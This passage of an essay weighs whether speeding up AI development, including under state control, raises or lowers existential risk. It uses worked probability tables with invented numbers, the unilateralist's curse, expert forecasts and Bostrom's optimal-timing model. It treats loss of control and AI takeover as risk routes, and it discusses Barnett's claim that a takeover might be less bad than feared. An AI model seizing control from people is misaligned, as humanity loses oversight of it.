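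A third check is to ask whether the argument would be convincing if China made it. If a Chinese official said that superintelligence is inevitable, that China is the most responsible country to build it, and that other countries should stand aside while China makes it safe and shares the benefits, most Americans wouldn't be reassured. They could fairly reply that the United States has contested elections and independent courts. But the American argument then depends on those institutions being able to control a secret project that has superintelligence, which is much less certain than their existence. The same check works on a treaty. Americans who would refuse to freeze AI development while China was ahead shouldn't expect China to agree to a freeze while America is ahead.

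The last check is whether the conclusion came before the reasons. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Eight years later he made a similar objection to government reviews of powerful new AI models. He first made the argument before these models existed, so it can't have started from a study of their dangers. It could still be correct, since rules might slow American companies in both cases, but anyone who relies on it now should look for evidence about advanced AI itself.

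### The unilateralist's curse

Someone might try all these checks, still believe that speeding up AI would save the world, and be able to speed it up. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason to hesitate even then. Suppose several developers, all wanting only what is best for humanity, can each release a powerful technology, and their estimates of its value vary at random around the truth. If each acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

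Suppose that releasing the technology would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and that the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that release would be good. The chance that at least one of *N* developers makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84^N,

or about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project, may have been in this position in 1939, when he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. At first he planned to tell nobody, and other scientists may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

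Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in such situations become more reluctant to act alone. They could pool their evidence, hold a vote, or ask themselves whether they would still go ahead if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of the model, a person who alone can act should do so if they estimate its value to be above 0, but when four people can each act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 1. In 1974, American microbiologists decided together to suspend some genetic engineering research until a conference could discuss its safety.

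The same reasoning applies to anyone who can spoil a joint effort. If a treaty needs every major power to sign, the government that thinks least of it can block it. The unilateralist's curse therefore makes restraint harder in two ways, because any one developer can speed up and any one of those governments can refuse to sign. It also gives a lone activist reason to doubt their own judgment that sabotaging a data centre would save the world.

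Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of deferring to others. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues who could have leaked them presumably thought it would do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse isn't a flaw in collective action as such, since rational people who allow for it are less affected. Both objections have some force, but a leak like Ellsberg's could not have ended humanity, and the case for deferring to others is stronger when nobody could undo the mistake.

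The model fits a race less well if a rival is certain to act, because holding back would then prevent nothing. But each developer can say this about the others, and each may be wrong. A vote could settle the matter only if the right people took part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the means because they thought the action harmful. If only the leading AI companies voted on whether to speed up, those who had refused to build such AI because it seemed too dangerous would have no say.

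## How could the net effect be estimated?

Fast development under state control would probably make some disasters less likely and others more likely. To estimate the net effect, someone has to assign a probability to each route to catastrophe, with and without the policy, and combine them. The probabilities will be rough, but they let people see exactly where they disagree. It's best to choose them before calculating the answer, because anyone can adjust the probabilities until they get the result they wanted.

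### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented, and the calculation treats the routes as independent. It leaves out dangers unrelated to AI, which would probably add little risk over a few years.

| Route | Without the policy | With fast, state-controlled development |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | *x* |
| War between great powers | 3% | 5% |
| Misuse by small groups | 3% | 1.5% |
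| Permanent tyranny | 4% | 8% |

Without the policy, the chance of avoiding all four disasters is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.813, so the total risk is 18.7%. With the policy, the chance is

(1 − *x*) × 0.95 × 0.985 × 0.92 = (1 − *x*) × 0.861.

If the risk of losing control stays at 10%, the total risk rises to 22.5%. To break even, the policy has to cut the risk of losing control by almost half, to about 5.6% (the value of *x* for which 1 − *x* = 0.813/0.861).

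If permanent tyranny counts half as much as extinction, we enter it as 2% and 4% instead of 4% and 8%. The break-even figure is then about 7.6%, so a cut of about a quarter is enough.

The break-even figure is more useful than the total because there is some evidence to judge it by. Whether a government project would nearly halve the risk of losing control depends on things like how long a lead the project would have, whether its leaders would pause, and how much a month of safety research achieves. Nobody can check whether the total risk is 18.7%, and whoever estimated it might have said 12% or 25% on another day.

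Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change to the example | Break-even risk of losing control |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| The policy doesn't reduce misuse | 4.1% |
| War rises from 1% to 1.5%, not from 3% to 5% | 7.0% |
| The policy doesn't increase tyranny | 9.5% |
| The policy raises tyranny to 12% | 1.3% |
| Tyranny counts twice as much as extinction | 0.9% |

The lower figures for war may be more realistic. On the earlier assumption that one great-power war in 20 would be existential, a 3% existential risk from war implies a 60% chance of war, while a 1% risk implies a 20% chance and a 1.5% risk implies a 30% chance. But tyranny affects the estimate more than war does, and people disagree about how likely it is and how bad it would be.

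The result also depends on the starting risk of losing control. If that risk is 20%, the policy must cut it by a fifth to break even. If it is 50%, a cut of a twentieth is enough. If it is below 4.7%, even eliminating it would not be enough.

### Changing the alternative

Now suppose that the policy would cut the risk of losing control to 7%, for a total of 19.9%. Here is how that compares with several alternatives, whose figures are also invented:

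| Alternative | Loss of control | War | Misuse | Tyranny | Total | Effect of choosing the policy instead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 10% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 18.7% | +1.2 |
| Regulated industry | 7% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 15.1% | +4.8 |
| Open race | 16% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 27.2% | −7.3 |
| Treaty that holds | 4% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 12.4% | +7.5 |
| Treaty that collapses | 15% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 25.6% | −5.6 |

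The policy looks better only when compared with the open race or the collapsed treaty. A treaty is better than the policy only if its chance of holding is above about 43%.

AI could keep advancing under a treaty. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario by forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's team in which the United States and China agree on a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Even with this slowdown, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s.

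The results of formal models depend just as much on what state control is compared with. In one of Currie's examples, humanity has a 67% chance of survival if a benevolent planner decides how far to use AI, but a 25% chance if two closely matched teams race. If one team has a large enough lead, it can behave exactly as the planner would, and survival is then just as likely as under the planner. A government that takes over the leading companies gets the planner's result only if it is as benevolent as the planner and has no close rival abroad.

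### Speed without control, and control without speed

Comparing the whole package with the baseline hides which half does the work. Suppose that speeding up private companies gives risks of 12% for loss of control, 4% for war, 3.5% for misuse and 4.5% for tyranny. Suppose also that state control at normal speed gives 6%, 3.5%, 1.5% and 7%. The totals are:

| | Private companies | State control |
|---|---|---|
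| Normal speed | 18.7% | 16.9% |
| Fast | 22.1% | 19.9% |

With these numbers, the joint policy is worse than doing nothing, but state control alone is better. Someone who assessed only the joint policy would therefore reject state control along with the harmful speedup. With other numbers, state control could be harmful too. If it raised the risk of tyranny to 12% instead of 7%, the total risk under state control at normal speed would be 21.4%.

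Slowing AI down can also increase state control. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work from companies into the military, where it would be less open and safety research might be less competent. A fair estimate of a pause's net effect has to include that possibility.

A national policy would also have a larger effect than one person or company acting alone. If the increase from 18.7% to 22.1% came from bringing AI forward by two years, and each day contributed equally, an engineer who brought it forward by one day would add about 0.005 percentage points. An engineer would add almost nothing by taking a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled.

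But scaling a national policy down like this can give the wrong sign. China would hardly notice one engineer, but might respond to a national programme with one of its own. The effect of going faster can also reverse as the speed increases. In the growth model with low transition risk (*b* = 0.02), going slightly faster than normal lowers the risk, but going more than five times as fast raises it.

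### When one disaster makes another more likely

The routes aren't independent. A chaotic period of AI development could raise every risk, and good international relations could lower them all. Suppose half of all possible futures are calm, with no risk, and the other half are turbulent, with twice the risks in the original example. The average probability of each route stays the same, but the total risk falls from 18.7% to 17.5% because more of the disasters occur in the same futures, and the total counts each lost future only once. The break-even figure rises only slightly, from 5.6% to 5.7%.

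One route to catastrophe can make another more likely. A great-power war that humanity survived, for example, might still lead governments to rush out unsafe AI. Suppose such a war would add ten percentage points to the risk of losing control of AI, and the policy raises the chance of war from 20% to 30%. The policy would then add one point to the risk of losing control, which cancels almost a quarter of the reduction it needs to break even. An estimate that counts only the wars that destroy humanity directly would leave out this effect.

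### What experts and forecasters think

Estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people tried to resolve their disagreement about the risk. The worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), put it at 0.12%.

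Given the other inputs in the example, the worried experts should accept the policy if it would cut the risk of losing control by a fifth, while no cut would be large enough for the sceptics. The two groups could therefore agree about all the policy's effects and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

The best recent figures on speed are in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these chances:

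| By the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts often said that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. This is some evidence against speeding up, but the two scenarios differ in how capable AI is by 2030, not in whether anyone chose to accelerate it. In the "slow" world, AI only assists people, and some experts may have thought AI there would never get much further. Humanity could also recover from losing 10% of its people.

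The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected little change. This supports raising the figure for tyranny when AI speeds up, but by less than 25 points, because most authoritarian governments aren't permanent.

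Estimates that depend on policy are rarer. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of careful work, and at 75% if almost nobody tries to prevent one. Two other plans fall in between. In one, the American government secures one to three years for safety work, and in the other, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. These are one researcher's guesses, and they depend mainly on political will. A government project that used its lead for safety work would be close to the American government plan, but one that only raced could be close to the 75% case.

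Nobody asked these people to compare a fast American project with the alternatives, so the most important input remains a guess. Forecasters' records on AI are also mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that progress on AI benchmarks has been faster than participants in a 2022 tournament expected. The superforecasters had given only a 1% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, compared with 9% among experts in the field.

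### A single fact could reverse the answer

Bostrom calls a consideration "crucial" if taking it into account would overturn a conclusion. Suppose someone argues that speeding up American AI is good because it lengthens the American lead. If China can steal the models, the lead disappears and both countries have just gone faster. If better security stops the theft, the lead survives, but China has more reason to attack. After two such reversals, we shouldn't be very confident that there won't be another.

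Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, suggests that selfish people who value their own survival may accept a larger risk than would be good for humanity, so spreading better safety techniques might not always make everyone safer. Suppose a ruler would launch superintelligence at a 15% risk but not at a 30% risk. A technique that cuts the risk from 30% to 15% would lead the ruler to launch, raising the actual risk from zero to 15%.

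An estimate can allow for facts that nobody has thought of. If a policy seems to lower the risk by three percentage points, but there is a 40% chance that some overlooked fact would turn this into a three-point increase, the expected reduction is only 0.6 points. The policy is still worth choosing if it is free and easy to undo, but not if it costs trillions of dollars or is permanent.

Leaving home a minute early could change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that our ignorance of such effects is harmless, because we have no more reason to expect a good distant effect than a bad one. Speeding up AI poses a harder problem, of the kind Greaves calls complex cluelessness, because we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and don't know how to weigh them.

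One response is to use a range of probabilities. If someone can say only that the policy in the example would cut the risk of losing control to between 4% and 8%, the total risk lies between 17.4% and 20.8%. The baseline of 18.7% falls inside that range, so the calculation doesn't show whether the policy would raise or lower the total risk. Others reply that we still have to act, and should use our best single guess. With a guess of 6%, the policy would raise the total risk by less than half a percentage point.

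*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) recommends judging AI policy by its effects in the near future, because they are the only ones we can predict with any reliability. But the risk of extinction in the next few decades is a near-term effect too. A commenter, Charlie Guthmann, adds that some long-run outcomes are easier to predict than others. Someone five million years ago who knew that humans were coming could have guessed that humans would dominate chimpanzees, and perhaps that chimpanzees would decline, without being able to predict many details. Guthmann also objects that people can't claim to be clueless about AI's harms and then take its benefits for granted.

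### Keeping options open

Uncertainty is a reason to prefer choices that a government can reverse. Suppose there is an equal chance that merging the AI companies would lower existential risk by four points or raise it by six. Merging them now raises the risk by one point on average. But suppose the government prepares for a merger, waits for evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, and merges the companies only if the evidence is favourable. The expected change is then

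0.5 × 0.8 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0.2 × 6 = −1 point.

Waiting is better than merging now or ruling out a merger, as long as the wait adds less than one point of risk.

Bostrom finds a similar benefit from testing AI before launch. In this model, nobody knows at first which of seven values, from 1% to 99%, the risk has, and an AI system with a risk of 20% fails a test 20% of the time. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to about 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk, because some systems pass early. These benefits depend on leaders being willing to delay the launch after a failed test.

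A pause can also limit later choices. Bostrom points out that if governments pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban.

### If only people alive today count

The calculations so far treat existential catastrophe as the thing to avoid. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* instead looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most years of life. Let p₀ be the risk of launching now, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. The best delay is

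t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is below 1. With m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, Bostrom gets these delays:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 0 | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
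| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very slowly, people die during a delay that brings little benefit, and if it improves very quickly, a short delay is enough.

The best delay changes with the assumptions. It is 8 months if the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. It rises to 2.6 years if people also value each future year 3% less than the one before. If, in addition, life after superintelligence would be twice as good, it drops to zero.

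The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% of people a year. The actual rate is about 0.8%, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are still far from old age. With a rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years long.

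Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up sharply once AGI exists. If AGI is five years away and launching it now would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, the best plan in this version is to get AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. The risk at launch would then be about 10.5%, compared with about 8.1% after waiting the five years and pausing for just as long. So accelerating is the better plan in this version even though it makes an AI catastrophe more likely.

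Counting future generations greatly changes the best time to launch superintelligence. Binder's model compares the risk of launching with the background risk of waiting, and the best time to launch is when waiting another year would no longer raise humanity's overall chance of survival. Suppose the AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. If other dangers add 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 22 years, by which time the AI risk is about 1%. If they add 0.5% a year, the best delay is about 7.5 years. With Bostrom's values and the same AI risk, the best plan is to launch at once.

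Critics in the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper said that this choice of values practically determines the conclusion, because there is little left to calculate if humanity should gamble everything on longer lives for the present generation and only AI can provide them. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments already care far more about living citizens than about distant generations. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

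Another objection is that some outcomes are worse than death. Suppose there is a chance *y* that superintelligence leads to 1,400 years of life as bad as a normal life is good. The condition for launching becomes

(1 − *x* − 2*y*) × 1,400 > 40.

If *y* is 30%, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97% to 37%.

People may also not want to gamble on superintelligence. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds it. Others said medical research might extend lives without it. Bostrom agrees that progress in such research would justify a longer delay, but notes that it has been slow.

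### Barnett's case for acceleration

Barnett also wants AI sooner to benefit people alive today, and does not argue that this would lower existential risk. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would hardly reduce that chance.

He also argues that an AI takeover would be less like an asteroid impact than people suppose. An asteroid could end all intelligent life on Earth, but AI that replaced humanity might build its own civilisation. A takeover would still be a disaster for eight billion people, but one to weigh against the billions of lives that AI could save or improve.

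A commenter, David Denkenberger, replied that a future run by AI is very unlikely to be exactly as valuable as one run by people, so who controls it still matters enormously. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it, in which case the long-run difference would be small. But his argument holds only if it is nearly certain that people will eventually lose control. Even a small chance of keeping it would leave a huge amount at stake for anyone who thinks humans would make better use of the future. Toby Tremlett pointed out that AI might also help someone kill everyone with a biological weapon before AI could survive without people, leaving neither people nor AI.

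Barnett thinks delaying AI by one year would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but delaying it by ten years to cut that chance by one point would not, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. The break-even point lies between these examples. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, and only deaths among people now alive count, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

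AI probably couldn't prevent all of these deaths. Guthmann notes that a new drug takes at least about seven years to win approval. A fixed lag wouldn't change the calculation much, since a one-year delay to AI would still make the cures arrive a year later. But if laboratories, trials or politics are the bottleneck in medicine, delaying AI would cause fewer deaths, and a smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay.

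Barnett doubts that delay would achieve even that, because cars, planes and anaesthesia became safer through widespread use, not through pauses. Another commenter, titotal, replied that people learn from a technology more easily when it changes gradually, which is a reason not to speed it up. The comparison also applies only to failures that people survive.

The disagreement about delay can be narrow, even on Barnett's values. If a two-year pause cut Barnett's 4% risk of extinction by a third to a half, as Ryan Greenblatt estimates it would for the risk of an AI takeover, it would avoid 1.3 to 2 percentage points of risk. It would need to avoid about 1.6 points to be worthwhile.
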